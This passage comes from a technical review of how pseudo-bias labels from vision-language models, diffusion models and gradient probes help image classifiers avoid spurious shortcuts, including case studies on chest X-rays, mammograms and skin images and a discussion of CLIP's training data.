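| LLE | Yes | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |
| BAdd | Yes | 91.0 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| LfF | No | 97.2 | 11.6 | 18.4 | 63.2 |
| JTT | No | 95.9 | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
| MAVias | No | 92.8 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 6.7 |

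When both shortcuts conflict with the class, MAVias classifies about 86% of the images correctly, and group DRO with human labels about 75%. Since group DRO does poorly here even with human labels, better pseudo-bias labels alone would not be enough for it. MAVias doesn't form groups, so it avoids the problem of tiny ones. Two methods that use human labels did slightly better than MAVias. They are LLE, from the creators of UrbanCars, and BAdd, which is also by Sarridis and colleagues. The scores for the other methods come from earlier papers, so differences in training may account for some of the gaps.

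MAVias detected the inserted objects because its tagging model, RAM, takes the images as input. "Cow" and "bull" were among the ten main irrelevant tags for country cars, alongside "rural" and "road". The extra layer that predicts the class from the tags was right for 98.4% of the city cars in the training set when both shortcuts matched the class, and for none of the ten city cars when neither did. The tags must therefore have captured most of the information that made the shortcuts useful.

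Alavi also proposes a method that starts from the images. A vision-language model describes the images that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about, and those it classifies most confidently. A language model turns the differences between the two sets into hypotheses about shortcuts, and the method tests each hypothesis by editing images. When the available edits included those used to build the benchmark, it beat every method that used group labels on UrbanCars and Waterbirds. It did worse with edits made by an image generator, so finding the shortcut was easier than producing a clean edit.

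### Pushing similar pairs apart

A method without text doesn't need anyone to name the shortcut, so it can correct one that nobody knows or can describe. It can also use an image network that was never trained on captions. But users don't learn what the shortcut was, so they can't judge whether the classifier should ignore it. A text-free method also needs a further assumption because of Lin and colleagues' impossibility result.

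Mertia and colleagues assume that two images of different classes probably share a shortcut if CLIP gives them very similar vectors. In UrbanCars, two images with the same class and the same kind of background have an average cosine similarity of 0.630. The average falls to 0.589 when only the background differs and to 0.584 when only the class differs, so the background affects similarity almost as much as the class does.

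They then looked at all 16 million pairs of training images from different classes:

| What the pair shares | All pairs | 986 most similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shortcut | 81.9% | 5.2% |
| Background only | 8.6% | 35.2% |
| Object only | 8.6% | 12.1% |
| Both | 0.9% | 47.6% |

Of the most similar pairs, 94.8% share at least one shortcut, compared with 18.1% of all pairs. If a city car and a country car share a background, that background must be unusual for one of them, so each such pair contains an image that breaks the correlation. The method doesn't have to work out which one it is. It learns a matrix $W$, applies it to all image vectors, and minimises

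$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal P}\max(0,\ s_{ij}-m_1)+\frac{1}{|\mathcal Q|}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal Q}\max(0,\ m_2-s_{ij})$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity after applying $W$. The set $\mathcal P$ contains the very similar pairs from different classes, which training pushes apart until their similarity falls to $m_1$. The set $\mathcal Q$ contains dissimilar pairs from the same class, which it pulls together until their similarity reaches $m_2$. CLIP itself stays unchanged.

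In the worst group with both shortcuts in conflict, the method averaged 81.2% accuracy over three runs, both with a linear classifier (standard deviation 0.9 points) and with class prompts (2.3 points). The best competitor, SEM, reached 61.3%. SEM also needs no named attribute, but it uses text, comparing class descriptions with 328 neutral captions. Both parts of the loss are necessary. In single runs, accuracy was 83.9% with both parts, 48.4% without the pulling part and 6.5% without the pushing part.

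Switching to a different image network helped about as much as the method did. A linear classifier on features from DINOv3, which was trained without text, reached 80.6% without debiasing, and adding the method got only two more of the 62 images correct. Much of the difficulty on UrbanCars therefore seems to come from CLIP's features, in which the car and its surroundings are hard to separate.

The results are less impressive with one shortcut. On Waterbirds, the method raised the linear classifier's worst-group accuracy from 73.7% to 80.0%, while DPT reached 86.5% with CLIP's labels and a frozen CLIP network. The method also has two thresholds and two margins, which Mertia and colleagues set for each dataset on validation images. If they chose these values by worst-group accuracy, as is usual, they needed bias labels for those images. The method's assumption may also fail when the classes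 themselves look alike. For example, images of two similar gull species would form many close pairs even without a shared background.

### Pseudo-bias labels from a diffusion model

D2CP makes pseudo-bias labels without words. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, first train a diffusion model, which learns to reconstruct images from noise. An encoder breaks each image into a fixed number of parts, or tokens, that guide the reconstruction, and different tokens tend to represent different properties. A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from the tokens. For each class $c$ and token $k$, D2CP computes

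$$r_{c,k}=\left|\bar E_{c,k}^{\top}\left(w_{1,k}-w_{0,k}\right)\right|$$

where $\bar E_{c,k}$ is the token's average over the most confidently classified images of the class, and $w_{1,k}$ and $w_{0,k}$ are the classifier's weights on that token for the two classes. D2CP treats the tokens with high scores in both classes as the shortcut, and a cut-off turns them into a 0 or 1 for each image. Like LfF, it assumes that the shortcut is easier to learn. On CelebA, swapping the chosen token between two faces mostly changed the apparent gender.

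The debiasing step does rely on pretraining. It freezes a pretrained image network, a ViT-B/16, and uses group DRO to train only a small number of added vectors. It also uses a second set of pseudo-labels from XRM, an earlier method that infers groups from the behaviour of a biased classifier. The table compares D2CP's worst-group accuracy (%) with that of methods that use human group labels.

| Dataset | D2CP | Group DRO | Best method with human labels | D2CP's gap to the best |
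|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 90.8 | 86.5 | 93.5 | −2.7 |
| CelebA | 91.8 | 88.3 | 92.0 | −0.2 |
| MetaShift | 82.2 | 80.3 | 83.2 | −1.0 |
| Coloured digits | 92.0 | 88.3 | 94.3 | −2.3 |

Zhao and colleagues call D2CP free of group labels, but, as with JTT, they chose which version to test by its worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which can't be computed without group labels. The diffusion model's labels also contribute less to the result than the table suggests. Without XRM, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 83.3% with these labels and 90.4% with the true ones, a loss of 7.2 points. The loss was 4.3 points on the coloured digits and 1.1 on CelebA. In a similar test by Jiang and colleagues, the loss with CLIP's labels was 0.6 points.

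Group DRO could still work on CelebA, even though D2CP recognised only 50.3% of the blond men in the training set as men, because D2CP mislabelled only 1.3% of the 22,880 blond women. The inferred group of blond men would therefore contain about 700 men and 300 women, a purity of 70%.

### Gradient probes

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcuts in a trained classifier without retraining it. Their method needs a separate set of images with class labels. It cuts these images into patches and, for each class, breaks the network's activations down into a small number of non-negative components, or concepts.

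The probe uses the classifier's mistakes. For each misclassified image, the method computes the small change in the activations that would do most to correct the prediction. If the network associates sea with waterbirds, the change might add "sea" to a waterbird in a forest that was misclassified as a landbird, or remove it from a landbird at the coast that was misclassified as a waterbird. A concept's score for a class is the average of two rates: how often the change switches the concept on in images of the class that the network missed, and how often it switches the concept off in images that the network wrongly assigned to the class. The method removes concepts with a score above 0.55 from the activations of every test image.

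The method's only pretrained components are image networks, a ResNet-18 for Waterbirds and a ResNet-50 for CelebA, which Vitry and colleagues trained further on each task. They used text only to name the concepts. NOVIC, an image classifier derived from CLIP, returned words such as "bamboo" for landbirds and "wave" for waterbirds. On CelebA the concepts concerned hair, lips and eye make-up, and none correlated strongly with gender.

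Removing the concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. Removing the same number of random concepts gave 43.7% and 45.4%. The improved scores are still about 28 and 35 points below group DRO with human labels, although its Waterbirds score comes from a larger network. Vitry and colleagues present the method as a lightweight check for classifiers that nobody can retrain. On coloured digits, the method lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to between 15.0% and 30.4%, depending on the images used to find the concepts. They suspect that the colour directions also contained information about the digits' shapes. PRISM-mini seems to have had the same problem on UrbanCars.

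## Studies in medical and satellite imaging

Kim and colleagues, who developed B2T, tried its captioning step on chest X-rays and satellite images, and the step failed on both. For ChestX-ray14, a collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the captioning model ClipCap produced "a picture of a patient with a broken nose" and "a picture of a woman with a broken neck". For FMoW, a collection of satellite images of buildings and land, it produced "a city from the air" and "a small village in the middle of the desert".

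The X-ray captions are nonsense. The satellite captions may well be true, but they would fit images from many classes. Words such as "city" or "air" would probably fit the misclassified and correctly classified images about equally well, so they would reveal no bias. Kim and colleagues concluded that B2T needs a captioning model trained for the field in question. Their evidence is a few example captions, and it covers only naming a bias. They did not test whether CLIP could label X-rays for an attribute a person had already named.

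### Retraining BLIP on radiology images

Limbu and Banerjee (2025), in *MedBLIP*, tried to make such a specialised captioner. They retrained BLIP on ROCO, a set of radiology images with figure captions from biomedical papers. CIDEr, a score for overlap in wording with the reference caption, rose from 0.029 to 0.092. They also compared the captions of four images with the reference captions:

| Image | Reference | BLIP | Retrained BLIP |
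|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | Nodules and scarring in the lungs | Scan of a large chest | Fluid around both lungs |
| Brain MRI | Symmetric bright area in the corpus callosum | Scan of the brain | Bright lesion in the left frontal lobe |
| Knee X-ray | Fracture of the right kneecap | Fracture of the left knee | Bone destruction in the right knee |
| Kidney ultrasound | Swollen right kidney with thick material inside | Small black-and-white area | Right kidney |

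The retrained model identified the type of scan each time and used medical vocabulary, but it never gave the correct finding. For the knee, it corrected the side but no longer mentioned the fracture. It also produced the caption about fluid around both lungs for another chest X-ray, which showed an enlarged heart and patches of denser lung. If a captioner defaults to a stock phrase like this, B2T could select the phrase as a keyword unless the scoring model can recognise the condition and filter the phrase out.

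Four cases are too few to estimate an error rate, and a pseudo-bias label doesn't always depend on a correct diagnosis. If the bias attribute were the type of scan, the retrained model's captions would have given the correct label for all four images. The comparison does show that a higher text score doesn't guarantee accurate content. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general model that Limbu and Banerjee also tested, had the highest similarity in meaning to the reference captions (0.908) but a CIDEr score of zero.

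### Shortcuts in medical images

The best-known shortcut in medical imaging is the chest tube. Doctors insert one to drain the air from around a collapsed lung (a pneumothorax), so a tube on an X-ray usually means the patient has already been diagnosed. A classifier that relies on the tube will tend to miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

Researchers treat calcifications, small deposits of calcium, as a shortcut that classifiers can use to predict cancer in mammograms. This case is less clear-cut, because some patterns of calcification do indicate cancer. But a classifier that relies on calcifications can miss cancers without them.

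Skin images contain shortcuts for both malignant and benign diagnoses. *MaskMedPaint* (Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi, 2024) cites studies in which pen markings and rulers appeared more often next to melanomas than next to healthy lesions. Coloured calibration patches appear with benign lesions in the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, add scanner artefacts, imaging protocols, hospital routines and demographic imbalances to the list. Hospitals often record these, so no model has to infer them from the image. One of their tests was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with the patient's recorded sex as the bias attribute. Across their datasets, the best results came from both balancing the training data and separating the features for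 the disease from those for the bias attribute. Both methods need labels for the bias attribute, so accurate pseudo-bias labels could be useful for methods other than group DRO.

### Three causes of labelling failure

**The model lacks the concept.** Mammography and ultrasound are *rare domains*, fields with few accurately described images in a general model's training data. For example, BLIP described a kidney as a "small, flat, black-and-white area." Rewording the prompt won't help if the model has never learned to connect the word with the right visual pattern. The model needs training on images from the field.

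**The text omits the attribute.** Radiologists mention chest tubes in their reports because a misplaced tube is dangerous. They have little reason to mention the scanner or the metal token at the edge of the film, so a model trained on their reports may learn nothing about either. Captions of satellite images have a similar problem. Lu and colleagues, who developed TIE*, used the region of the world as the bias attribute for satellite images, but a caption such as "a city from the air" doesn't mention the region. A record outside the image, such as the coordinates of a satellite photograph, can often supply the missing attribute.

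**The visual cue is small.** Many image networks, including common versions of CLIP, reduce every image to 224 × 224 pixels. At that size, a mammogram 24 cm tall has about one pixel per millimetre, and a single calcification is often smaller than a millimetre. Ghosh and colleagues gave their mammogram classifier images of 1,520 × 912 pixels, which have about 28 times as many pixels. Even a cue that remains visible after the reduction, such as a ruler along one edge, is encoded in the same single vector as everything else in the picture. Cropping the image or using a higher resolution can help, but adding more text can't.

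These causes can occur together, and a wrong label doesn't reveal which of them is responsible.

### LADDER on chest X-rays and mammograms

For the NIH X-rays, Ghosh and colleagues ran LADDER with CXR-CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on chest X-rays, and with radiology reports from another collection, MIMIC-CXR. For mammograms they used Mammo-CLIP and sentences in the style of radiology reports. Their results therefore don't show that ordinary CLIP can label medical images.

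The NIH task was to detect pneumothorax in 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, with chest tubes as the bias attribute. The two mammography sets were RSNA, with 11,913 patients, 486 of whom had cancer, and VinDr, with 5,000 examinations from Vietnam. The bias attribute in both was calcification.

LADDER found the expected attribute in all three. For pneumothorax, the three hypotheses closest to the known bias were chest tubes, a pocket of trapped air, and the size of the pneumothorax. Only the tubes are a shortcut, and the other two describe the disease itself, so a doctor would have to sort the list before anyone retrained the classifier.

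Finding calcifications was easier for LADDER than it sounds, because it chose from a short list that included them. The template sentences were based on annotated findings from VinDr, one of the two test sets, which covered only about ten kinds, such as masses, skin thickening and calcifications. LADDER couldn't have identified a marker or a scanner artefact from these sentences.

**Slice-discovery precision.** To check whether LADDER picks out the right images, Ghosh and colleagues used precision@10:

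$$\mathrm{P@10}=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\max_{j}\frac{\left|\mathrm{top}_{10}(\hat s_j)\cap s_i\right|}{10}$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_l$ are the true slices (the groups that break the correlation), and $\mathrm{top}_{10}(\hat s_j)$ contains the ten images that most clearly belong to the inferred slice $\hat s_j$. The measure pairs each true slice with the inferred slice that matches it best. On the medical datasets, Ghosh and colleagues report a 50% improvement over Domino and Facts, another clustering method. But the measure covers only ten images per slice, while the purity of a training group depends on all its images, including those near the cut-off.

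**Worst-group accuracy.** The table compares LADDER with ordinary training and with methods that use human bias labels, in per cent.

| Method | Human bias labels | NIH | RSNA | VinDr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 60.3 | 69.8 | 45.6 |
| JTT | Validation set | 70.4 | 68.5 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 71.1 | 72.3 | 67.1 |
| DFR | Yes | 70.5 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| LADDER | No | 76.2 | 76.4 | 82.5 |

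LADDER beat the best of these methods that used human labels by 5.1 points on NIH, 4.1 on RSNA and 14.4 on VinDr. Better labels for tubes or calcifications are unlikely to be the reason, because DFR retrains the last layer in a similar way and had the annotated attribute. But LADDER trains a separate last layer for each hypothesis, which lets it correct for several attributes at once. That may be a real advantage, but it means the table doesn't compare model-made labels with human ones.

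The "worst-group accuracy" for these datasets is also unusual because it is the accuracy on one fixed group: patients with pneumothorax but no tube, or patients with cancer or an abnormal mammogram but no calcifications. Everyone in these groups is ill, so a classifier could score higher just by reporting illness more often. The other published measure, average AUROC, wouldn't show this because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the images. It was slightly lower for LADDER than for ERM on all three sets (86.8% against 87.4% on NIH, for example). Ruling out the possibility that LADDER just reports illness more often would require the error rate among healthy patients. The paper averages three runs but lists a spread of 0.0 for every medical score in the table, so the variation between runs is unknown.

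LADDER's most striking result calls for similar caution. Among pneumothorax patients, the classifier was right for about 98% of those whom LADDER labelled as having a chest tube and 31% of the rest. With the annotated tube labels, its accuracy on patients without a tube was 60.3%. LADDER computes its labels from the classifier's features. If the classifier misses a pneumothorax, its features for that image probably resemble those of a healthy patient and are a poor match for sentences about treated pneumothorax. Part of the gap between 98% and 31% would then appear even if chest tubes did not affect the classifier's predictions.

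**Other vision-language models.** Ghosh and colleagues replaced CXR-CLIP with GLoRIA, MedCLIP and MedKLIP on the NIH images, and LADDER found chest tubes with each. They conclude that the choice of model has little effect. However, they compared only the attributes LADDER named, and all four models specialise in medical images. The test didn't include ordinary CLIP, so it can't show how much the specialised training contributes.

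A test without any retraining gives better evidence that CXR-CLIP recognises the relevant attributes. Adding attributes from LADDER's hypotheses to the class prompts raised CXR-CLIP's accuracy on NIH from 49.2% to 68.2%. Ghosh and colleagues present this as an improvement in classification, but their example prompts for Waterbirds include the background, placing the waterbird "on docks and boats". If the NIH prompts named chest tubes in the same way, the gain came at least partly from using chest tubes as a shortcut.

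Real text mattered more for X-rays than for photographs. Ghosh and colleagues had two chest X-ray models, CheXagent and RaDialog, write reports for the correctly classified images. Using these in place of sentences retrieved from real reports gave worse results. For mammograms and skin images, the researchers found no report-writing model good enough to try.

**Patient records.** LADDER also found differences that no report would mention. GPT-4o used the records attached to the RSNA mammograms to propose two possible biases, the patient's age and the way the file encodes brightness. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and the rest, and by 10 points between the two brightness formats.

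### Labels from forty example images

A user can also show the model examples instead of describing the attribute. Nadir, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *SpurCon*, had a person label 20 images for each value of the bias attribute, half from each class. BiomedCLIP, a version of CLIP trained on biomedical images and text, turns these into vectors. Every other image then gets the value whose average vector it resembles most:

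$$\mu_s=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}z_i^{(s)},\qquad \hat s(x)=\arg\max_{s}\ \cos\big(z(x),\mu_s\big)$$

In this formula, $z_i^{(s)}$ is the vector of the $i$-th example with value $s$, $N$ is 20, and $z(x)$ is the vector of the new image. Taking half the examples from each class keeps the average for "has a device" from simply representing ill patients. The method works even if nobody can describe the attribute in words, provided BiomedCLIP's image vectors encode it.

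These labels had an AUC of 97.3% for medical devices in CheXpert and 80.9% for rulers in ISIC 2020, a set of skin images. Size may partly explain the difference, since tubes and wires often cross much of an X-ray, while a ruler lies near the edge of a skin image. Nadir and colleagues also cropped the skin images to their centre, which may have removed parts of some rulers.

The figure for CheXpert looks better than it is. Nadir and colleagues published the true and inferred sizes of the groups in their training and validation images:

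| Group | True size | Inferred size |
|---|---|---|
| No finding, no device | 17,271 | 17,148 |
| No finding, device | 221 | 344 |
| Pneumothorax, no device | 690 | 307 |
| Pneumothorax, device | 16,018 | 16,401 |

The labeller can have found at most 44% of the 690 pneumothorax patients without a device, because it placed only 307 patients in that group. A classifier relying on devices would miss these patients. In the other minority group, at most 221 of the 344 images the labeller placed there (64%) can be correct. The AUC is high despite these errors because the class and the device almost coincide. A labeller that ignored devices and marked every pneumothorax patient as having one would have an AUC of 97.4% on these images.

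Even so, using the labels improved the worst-group accuracy of a simple linear classifier on BiomedCLIP's vectors. On CheXpert, it rose from 35.6% to 71.0% when Nadir and colleagues weighted the training images according to the inferred groups. The two classes are about equally large, so nearly all of this gain must come from the device labels. Their full method, SpurCon, also trains a small network that pulls images of the same class together, most strongly if they come from the same patient and differ in the device label. This raised worst-group accuracy another two points, to 73.0%. They didn't run a comparison with true labels on medical images, so it's unclear how much the missed patients lowered accuracy.

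On the skin images, weighting raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.6%, and SpurCon reached 65.0%. Less of this gain is due to the ruler labels, because benign lesions outnumber malignant ones by about 55 to 1 and balancing the classes alone would have helped. Nadir and colleagues also deliberately added errors. SpurCon still scored 58.9% when the person mislabelled 20% of the examples, but dropped to 54.7%, below the weighted linear classifier, when 20% of the inferred labels were flipped. Averaging 20 examples evidently cancels out some human mistakes, whereas errors in the final labels affect training directly. The ISIC test set has only 27 malignant lesions with rulers, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

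### General multimodal models as medical labellers

Some medical shortcuts are ordinary objects that a general model can describe. In *S²COPE*, Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026) used unlabelled nature photographs to further train Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model with about 8 billion parameters, to describe what sets an image apart. CLIP scored several descriptions of each photograph by how much better they fitted that photograph than other photographs, and training made the higher-scoring descriptions more likely.

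On 29,967 skin images from ISIC, the model then produced phrases such as "orange circular marker" and "green circular patch", although it had received no information about the patches. Xiang and colleagues grouped similar phrases and used the ten groups that best matched the images with patches. Using CLIP to measure similarity to these phrases, they flagged 6,463 training images with 95.5% precision and 83.4% recall.

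They removed the flagged images and retrained a linear classifier, then tested it by inserting a patch into malignant images it had classified correctly. The patch caused errors on 74.9% of these images before filtering and still caused errors on 59.9% afterwards.

The missed images are a plausible reason. The precision and recall imply that about 7,400 images had patches and about 1,230 of them stayed in the training data. The patches come from a part of the archive that contains only benign lesions, so every remaining patch still indicated a benign lesion. Filtering made the shortcut rarer but added no counterexamples. Group DRO couldn't have solved this either, because the group of malignant lesions with patches is empty. When a group is empty, the labeller has to find almost every affected image, or somebody has to add patches to images of malignant lesions.

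This result depended on more human input than "self-supervised" in the paper's title suggests. Xiang and colleagues chose the ten groups of phrases using human labels that identified which images came from the part of the archive with patches. A user without such labels would have to pick out the suspicious phrases by reading them, which is feasible for "green circular patch" but harder for a subtle change in skin texture. The experiment also doesn't show that the extra training was necessary. The error rates before and after filtering both come from the same model with the extra training, so the original Qwen3-VL might have found the patches just as well.

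A general model can also rely on the shortcut it is supposed to label. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) presents a method for finding which concepts influence a model's answers. When a model classified chest X-rays in CheXpert as normal or abnormal, one of the top concepts was "wiring", which covered pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. The model can therefore detect the wires it would need to label, but it also treats them as evidence of illness. The association could work in reverse too, making the model more likely to report a device in a patient who looks ill. Such errors would affect the minority groups, as CLIP's did on Waterbirds.

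Jin and colleagues argue that medical shortcuts are often hard to describe in words. They tested two methods that use text to adapt a classifier to new images. LADS shifts CLIP's image vectors in a direction given by a phrase, and ALIA turns automatic captions into instructions for an image generator. Rulers were associated with melanoma in the training images, but this pattern did not hold in the test images. Test accuracy was 14.6% with ordinary training, 10.6% with ALIA and 18.3% with LADS. Covering everything except the lesion gave 38.5%, and a classifier trained on a larger set with artefact annotations reached 74.2%. Rulers are easy to name, so the difficulty of describing shortcuts can't be the only obstacle. Both methods also have to change the image or its vector correctly, which labelling doesn't require.

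Qwen3-VL-8B is small, and Gemini 1.5 Flash dates from 2024. Larger and newer models may well recognise more medical artefacts, but the results from these two models cannot show how many more.

### Glaucoma screening without demographic labels

If no labeller is reliable, one alternative is to give more weight to images that the model finds difficult. Akash, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Bias in VLMs for Glaucoma Detection Without Protected Attribute Supervision*, did this with photographs of the retina and the matching clinical notes from 10,000 patients. They retrained CLIP on these pairs without using any demographic information. In each batch, their method finds the image-note pairs with the highest loss and gives image $m$ the weight

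$$w_m=\max\left\{0,\ \left(\nabla\ell_{\mathrm{hard}}\right)^{\top}\nabla\ell_m\right\}$$

where $\ell_{\mathrm{hard}}$ is the loss on the hardest pairs and $\ell_m$ is a loss on image $m$ alone. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction in which a loss changes fastest as the network's weights change. An image counts for more if learning from it would also reduce the loss on the hardest pairs, and for nothing if it would increase that loss.

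The recorded demographics were used only for evaluation. The table shows the equalized-odds gap (lower is fairer), which is the largest difference between groups in the rate of correct glaucoma detections plus the largest difference in the rate of false alarms.

| Attribute | CLIP | With reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 24.0 | 36.4 |
| Gender | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| Ethnicity | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Language | 22.3 | 16.0 |
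| Age | 27.7 | 16.2 |
| Marital status | 46.9 | 28.6 |

The gap narrowed for four attributes and widened for race and gender. Some of the improvements are in very small groups. The AUC for Spanish speakers rose from 58.2% to 70.2%, but they make up 1.7% of the patients, or about 34 of the 2,000 in the test set. If half of them had glaucoma, the standard error of each AUC would be about nine points.

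Akash and colleagues also compare their method with FairCLIP, which uses demographic labels. FairCLIP's listed scores match those of unmodified CLIP after rounding in ten of the 17 groups. This is probably a copying error, and the comparison can't show whether demographic labels would have helped.

Like JTT, this method uses difficulty as a stand-in for group membership. A patient's photograph can be difficult to classify because it is blurred or the disease is at an early stage, and giving such images extra weight doesn't necessarily help any particular demographic group. Without evaluating results by race and gender, a clinic would not have noticed that those gaps had grown.

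### What a few case studies can establish

The CheXpert result shows that labels from a biomedical model and 40 human-labelled images can greatly improve a classifier, even when the labels miss more than half of one minority group. The ISIC result shows that a general model can find an artefact with bright colours and a simple shape. Neither gives a success rate for medical shortcuts in general, because researchers chose attributes they already knew about and could check. Tubes, rulers and coloured patches are all visible and have common names. A shortcut that nobody has annotated is likely to be harder to find, and this kind of test can't include it.

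ClipCap's failures on X-rays and satellite images are just as specific, because the model dates from 2021 and its captions don't show what current models produce. These captions are almost the only evidence discussed here on satellite images, and they don't measure label accuracy.

No study in this group repeats the most informative experiment from the standard benchmarks, in which Jiang and colleagues kept the training method fixed and changed only the labels. The NIH X-rays would suit this experiment because they already have chest tube annotations. Researchers could train the same classifier with tube labels from ordinary CLIP, CXR-CLIP, a current general model and human annotators, then report accuracy in all four groups, including the healthy patients. This would separate the effect of medical pretraining from the other differences between LADDER and its competitors.

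## The image-text data behind the labels, and what hand labels cost instead

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images. Mammo-CLIP, which labelled mammograms for LADDER, learned from about 14,000 screening reports. People wrote these captions and reports for purposes other than debiasing classifiers. CLIP can label land and water almost for free because web users had already written a huge number of captions that mention forests and lakes. In a field without such captions, someone has to pay for either the text or the labels.

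### Where the pairs come from

Text that describes a picture is much scarcer than pictures. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) considered training CLIP on YFCC100M, a public collection of 100 million photographs. Many of its "titles" were file names such as "20160716_113957.JPG", and some "descriptions" were camera settings. Only 15 million photographs had an English title or description in ordinary language.

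They searched the internet instead, using 500,000 queries. The queries included every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, along with common word pairs and the titles of popular articles. To limit the share of common subjects, they accepted at most 20,000 image-text pairs per query. If each pair counts towards one query, the average is 800 pairs, and at most 4% of the queries can have reached the limit. However, the limit can't add pictures of things that few people photograph and describe.

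*BLIP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) combined 14 million images from five existing collections with 115 million from LAION-400M. Two of the five have captions written by human annotators, and the rest of the text comes from the web. Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to filter *LAION-400M*, so BLIP's data depend partly on CLIP. If CLIP couldn't recognise something in an image, it probably gave even a correct caption a low score, and the pair was more likely to be removed.

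The medical models get their text from journals and hospitals. In *BiomedCLIP*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) extracted figures and captions from PubMed Central, a public archive of biomedical articles. CXR-CLIP and Mammo-CLIP were trained on radiology reports, but there weren't enough of these, so both teams also used images that had only labels. In *CXR-CLIP*, You, Gu and colleagues (2023) turned the labels into sentences using templates written by radiologists. Ghosh, Poynton and colleagues (2024) did much the same for mammograms in *Mammo-CLIP*.

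| Model | Amount of data | Source of the text |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million pairs | The internet |
| BLIP | 129 million images | Human captions and web text |
| BiomedCLIP | 15.3 million pairs | Figure captions from 4.4 million articles |
| CXR-CLIP | 222,628 X-ray studies with reports | MIMIC-CXR |
| | 306,174 more with labels only | Sentences generated from the labels of CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 |
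| Mammo-CLIP | 13,829 patients with reports (25,355 mammograms) | University of Pittsburgh Medical Center |
| | Up to 20,000 more mammograms with labels only | Sentences generated from the findings annotated in VinDr |

CLIP had about 29,000 times as many image-text pairs as Mammo-CLIP had patients with reports, a gap far too large for the difference in units to matter.

The generated sentences also add limited information, despite their number. ChestX-ray14's labels cover 14 diseases, so sentences made from them contain nothing about chest tubes or metal tokens. You et al. found that the extra images tended to improve disease classification but made the model worse at finding the original report for an X-ray. They suspect that the generated sentences diluted what the model had learned from real reports.

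BiomedCLIP's 15 million pairs are spread over about thirty types of image, including charts, microscope slides and scans. Zhang and colleagues estimate that its training set has no more radiology images than MIMIC-CXR, which they put at 377,110 pairs, so radiology makes up at most about 2.5% of the total. Nobody outside OpenAI can make such a count for ordinary CLIP, because the company hasn't released the training data. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025), an analysis of what Mammo-CLIP has learned, assumes that CLIP's training data included medical images only incidentally and contained no mammography reports.

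### Accuracy and the frequency of a concept

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured how a model's accuracy on a concept depends on the number of training pairs that contain it. They took 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets. Most were objects, but some were scenes such as "abbey" or activities such as "diving". They counted how often each concept appeared in five pretraining datasets (CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M, LAION-400M and LAION-Aesthetics) and tested ten CLIP models and 24 image generators trained on these datasets.

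To count the image-text pairs for each concept, a program first reduced the words in every caption to their dictionary forms and indexed the captions by word. For a concept of several words, it looked for captions that contained all of them. RAM++, a newer version of the tagging model in MAVias, then checked which concepts were visible in each image. A pair counted towards a concept only if the caption mentioned the concept and RAM++ detected it in the image.

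For every model and dataset, accuracy rose in a roughly straight line when Udandarao and colleagues plotted it against the logarithm of the frequency $f$:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}(f)\approx a+b\,\log_{10}f$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of pairs therefore adds the same number of points, $b$. As an illustration, suppose that $b$ is 10 points and that a concept with 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 40% (both figures are invented):

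| Pairs containing the concept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 43% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% |

An accuracy of 90% would take 100 million pairs, a quarter of CLIP's training set. A hospital that doubled its collection of reports would gain three percentage points of accuracy. The line can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and in some plots accuracy dips slightly for the most common concepts.

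Models might do better on common concepts only because the many training images of those concepts include near-copies of the test images. To rule this out, Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million images most similar to the test sets from a 200-million-pair version of LAION and repeated the analysis with models trained on the remaining 150 million. Accuracy was considerably lower, but it still rose with the logarithm of a concept's frequency. The same pattern appeared in models trained on 30 million artificial pairs, whose mix of concepts differed from that of the web.

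The controls don't rule out every alternative explanation, such as rare concepts being inherently harder to recognise. The tropical kingbird, one of the rarest concepts in the study, is easy to confuse with other kingbirds however many captions mention it. The trend lines also run through averages over many concepts, so they can't predict how well a model will recognise one particular attribute. The tests included satellite images, but none of the 17 classification datasets was medical, so applying the result to mammograms is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

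More web data of the same kind would improve performance on rare concepts only slowly. More than two thirds of the concepts had almost negligible frequencies, and mostly the same concepts were rare in each dataset, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.97. Udandarao and colleagues collected 130,000 images of 290 rare concepts, and 40 CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these than on ImageNet. Parashar and colleagues, who studied LAION-2B at about the same time, also found that CLIP does worse on rare concepts.

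However, larger models were catching up on the rare concepts. Among them, each additional point on ImageNet tended to come with about 1.6 more points on those concepts. These tests date from 2024, so today's general models may need fewer examples of a rare concept than the CLIP models did.

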